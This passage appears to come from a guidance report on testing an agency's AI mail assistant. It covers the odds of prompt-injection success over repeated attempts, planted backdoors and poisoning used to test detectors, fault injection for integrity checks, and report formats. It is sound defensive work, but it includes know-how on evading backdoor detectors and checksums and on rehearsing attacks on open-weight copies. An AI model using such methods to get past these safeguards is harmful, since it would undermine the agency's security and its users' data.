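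P = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. With p = 1% and k = 100, that is about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
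| 10% | 65% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

CAISI tested the effect of repetition by attempting each of its five attack goals 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had been independent with a 57% chance of success, the rate would have risen to almost exactly 100%, so that assumption doesn't describe the average.

One reason is that the goals differed in difficulty. Suppose, with invented figures, that the success rates for the five goals are 95%, 90%, 85%, 15% and 0%, which average 57%. After 25 independent attempts at each, the first three are practically certain to succeed, the fourth reaches 98% and the fifth stays at 0%, which raises the average to 80%. The formula is valid only for a single goal with a single success rate, and applying it to an average overstates the risk.

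Attempts at the same goal may not be independent either. If one wording in 100 always works on the agency's assistant and the other 99 never do, the measured success rate is 1%. An attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it 100 times has a 1% chance of success, because every attempt has the same result. An attacker who picks again at random before each of 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The measured rate is the same in both cases, so the tester has to report whether the attempts used different wordings.

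Test results also depend on the model's temperature setting. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran AgentDojo on 13 models at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token. This makes results easier to reproduce because repeating an attack will usually give the same outcome. If the agency runs its assistant at a higher temperature, an attack that failed in such a test may work on a later try.

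Attackers also learn from failure, which pushes the risk above the formula. If pᵢ is the chance that attempt i succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed, then

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ).

If each attack attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 39%. If the chance starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with each attempt, that probability is 83%.

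The agency can reduce the number of attempts an attacker makes by limiting how many e-mails from one sender reach the assistant and investigating senders whose messages the detector flags. It can also avoid telling senders why it held a message, since an explanation would help them write the next one. But an attacker who rehearses on a copy of the open-weight model makes most of the attempts where the agency can't see them, so the first e-mail to arrive may follow hundreds of earlier attempts.

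Developers publish injection results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Success rates from two cards cannot be compared without checking the number of attempts behind each. Suppose one card gives a success rate of 1% for a single attempt and another gives 20% after 100 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would correspond to about 0.2% per attempt (1 − 0.8^(1/100) ≈ 0.0022), so the second model would be more resistant despite its higher reported rate.

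The source of the attacks can matter even more, as CAISI's figures of 11% and 81% illustrate. The reader also needs to know which safeguards were on during the test. A company may test its model with classifiers that run on its own servers, and an agency that downloads the parameters does not get those classifiers. The agency should look for the figure for the model alone, then test the model again with the safeguards it will use.

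### Planted backdoors

Testing a backdoor detector requires models whose backdoors are already known, so testers usually plant them. One team trains a set of models with different triggers, hidden behaviours and numbers of poisoned records, and trains some clean models in the same way. A second team runs the detector without knowing which models have backdoors. The first team then counts how many backdoors the detector found and how many clean models it wrongly flagged.

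Tests of backdoor detectors can easily include too few clean models. To show with 95% confidence that a detector wrongly flags fewer than 5% of clean models, a team needs to test 59 of them without a false alarm, since 0.95^59 is just under 5%. Microsoft's test of its backdoor scanner used 13 clean models. Fine-tuning 59 copies of one model would take less compute than training 59 from scratch, but the copies would resemble each other, so the result might not hold for other models.

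To test a method that removes backdoors, the team measures how often the trigger works before and after applying the method, and checks whether the model still performs its normal tasks. The team should also try variations of the trigger, because the method may stop the exact phrase from working but not similar ones.

To test a filter for training data, testers should also train a model on the records the filter leaves and try the trigger, because the success rate of the backdoor matters more than the share of records removed. Suppose an attacker puts 300 poisoned records into the agency's archive and a filter removes 80% of them. The remaining 60 may be enough, since Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 poisoned examples to plant a reliable backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

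Tests with planted backdoors also need a second, adaptive round, in which the team planting them knows exactly how the detector works and chooses triggers and training methods to evade it. For a scanner that relies on the model repeating its poisoned training data, the team could use a trigger based on meaning, which is less likely to leak. Without this round, the test may cover only attackers who know nothing about the detector. Nasr and colleagues cite earlier studies in which researchers broke defences against poisoning and backdoors with stronger attacks.

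### Deliberate faults

Integrity checks are easier to test than input validation because the correct result is known in advance. Engineers introduce a fault on a copy of the server and see whether the check catches it. They mostly look for files that no digest covers and for ways to bypass the check.

| Fault on the test server | Correct result |
|---|---|
| One changed bit in a weight file | The model does not load, and the security team gets an alert |
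| An old, once-approved chat template beside the current weights | The same |
| An extra Python file that is not in the manifest | The same |
| A valid signature from an unapproved signer | The same |
| A file swapped after the check but before loading | The same |
| A new adapter attached to the running model | The server rejects it |
| A verification program that has stopped working | The assistant stays off |
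| A properly approved update | The model loads normally |

The last row tests for false alarms. If approved updates often fail, staff will learn to override the check.

These tests should cover the response as well as the alert. For each fault, the agency can record how long the alert took to reach a person, whether the assistant stopped sending mail as its SI-7(5) entry requires, and how long staff took to restore the approved files. Testing only the software would miss a failure of SI-7(2) such as an alert sent to the mailbox of someone who has left the agency.

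Checks on parameters in memory are less clear-cut, because an approximate checksum may miss small changes. Engineers can flip bits in a test copy and count how many flips the checksum detects, but the result depends on which bits they flip. In the common 16-bit format, ten bits hold the finer digits of a number and only one is the highest exponent bit, so about five-eighths of random flips will hit the finer digits. The detection rate for random flips is therefore a poor guide to how well the checksum would detect an attacker who picks the most damaging bits. Engineers should report the rate for each bit position and run a separate test with flips chosen to change the model's behaviour without tripping the checksum.

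### What a test report must state

Allahbakhsh and colleagues say that a penetration test report on an AI system should describe the vulnerable interface, the attacker's capabilities, the behaviour the attack caused, the attack's success rate or the conditions for reproducing it, the objective it defeated, the operational impact and a recommended remedy. They ask for a success rate because the same attack may work on one run and fail on the next.

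To compare two results, a reader needs more detail. The following entries would suit a test of injected e-mails against the mail assistant.

| Item | What the agency's report would state |
|---|---|
| System | The digests of the model and its chat template; the system prompt; the temperature |
| Safeguards | The detector's version and threshold; the tool rules in force; results with each safeguard on and off |
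| Attacker's knowledge | Whether testers knew the defences, could run a copy of the model and could see the detector's scores |
| Source of the attacks | A fixed collection, automated search or people; whether testers designed the attacks for this system |
| Effort | Hours of work, computing time and number of queries |
| Definition of success | "The mail server accepted a message containing another person's file", as checked by code |
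| Attempts | The number per goal, whether the wording changed and whether testers could learn from failures |
| Results | Successes and attempts for each goal, not only an average |
| Cost to ordinary work | Tasks completed with and without the safeguards; false positive rate on the agency's own mail |

The agency can usefully report separate success rates for drafts and sent messages. The draft rate measures how often the model follows the attacker's instructions, and the sent rate measures how often the rest of the system fails to stop the resulting message.

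The report should give counts as well as percentages, so readers can judge the uncertainty. If none of 200 independent attempts succeeded, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.5% for the success rate. If the testers instead used ten wordings on 20 letters each, and each wording either always works or never does, they tested only ten attacks, and the upper limit on the share of wordings that work is about 26%.

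These reports don't seem to have a common format yet. In January 2026, CAISI asked companies how they measure the security of their agents, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Until NIST settles on a format, the agency can write the items in the table into its contracts and ask any vendor that quotes a success rate to fill them in.
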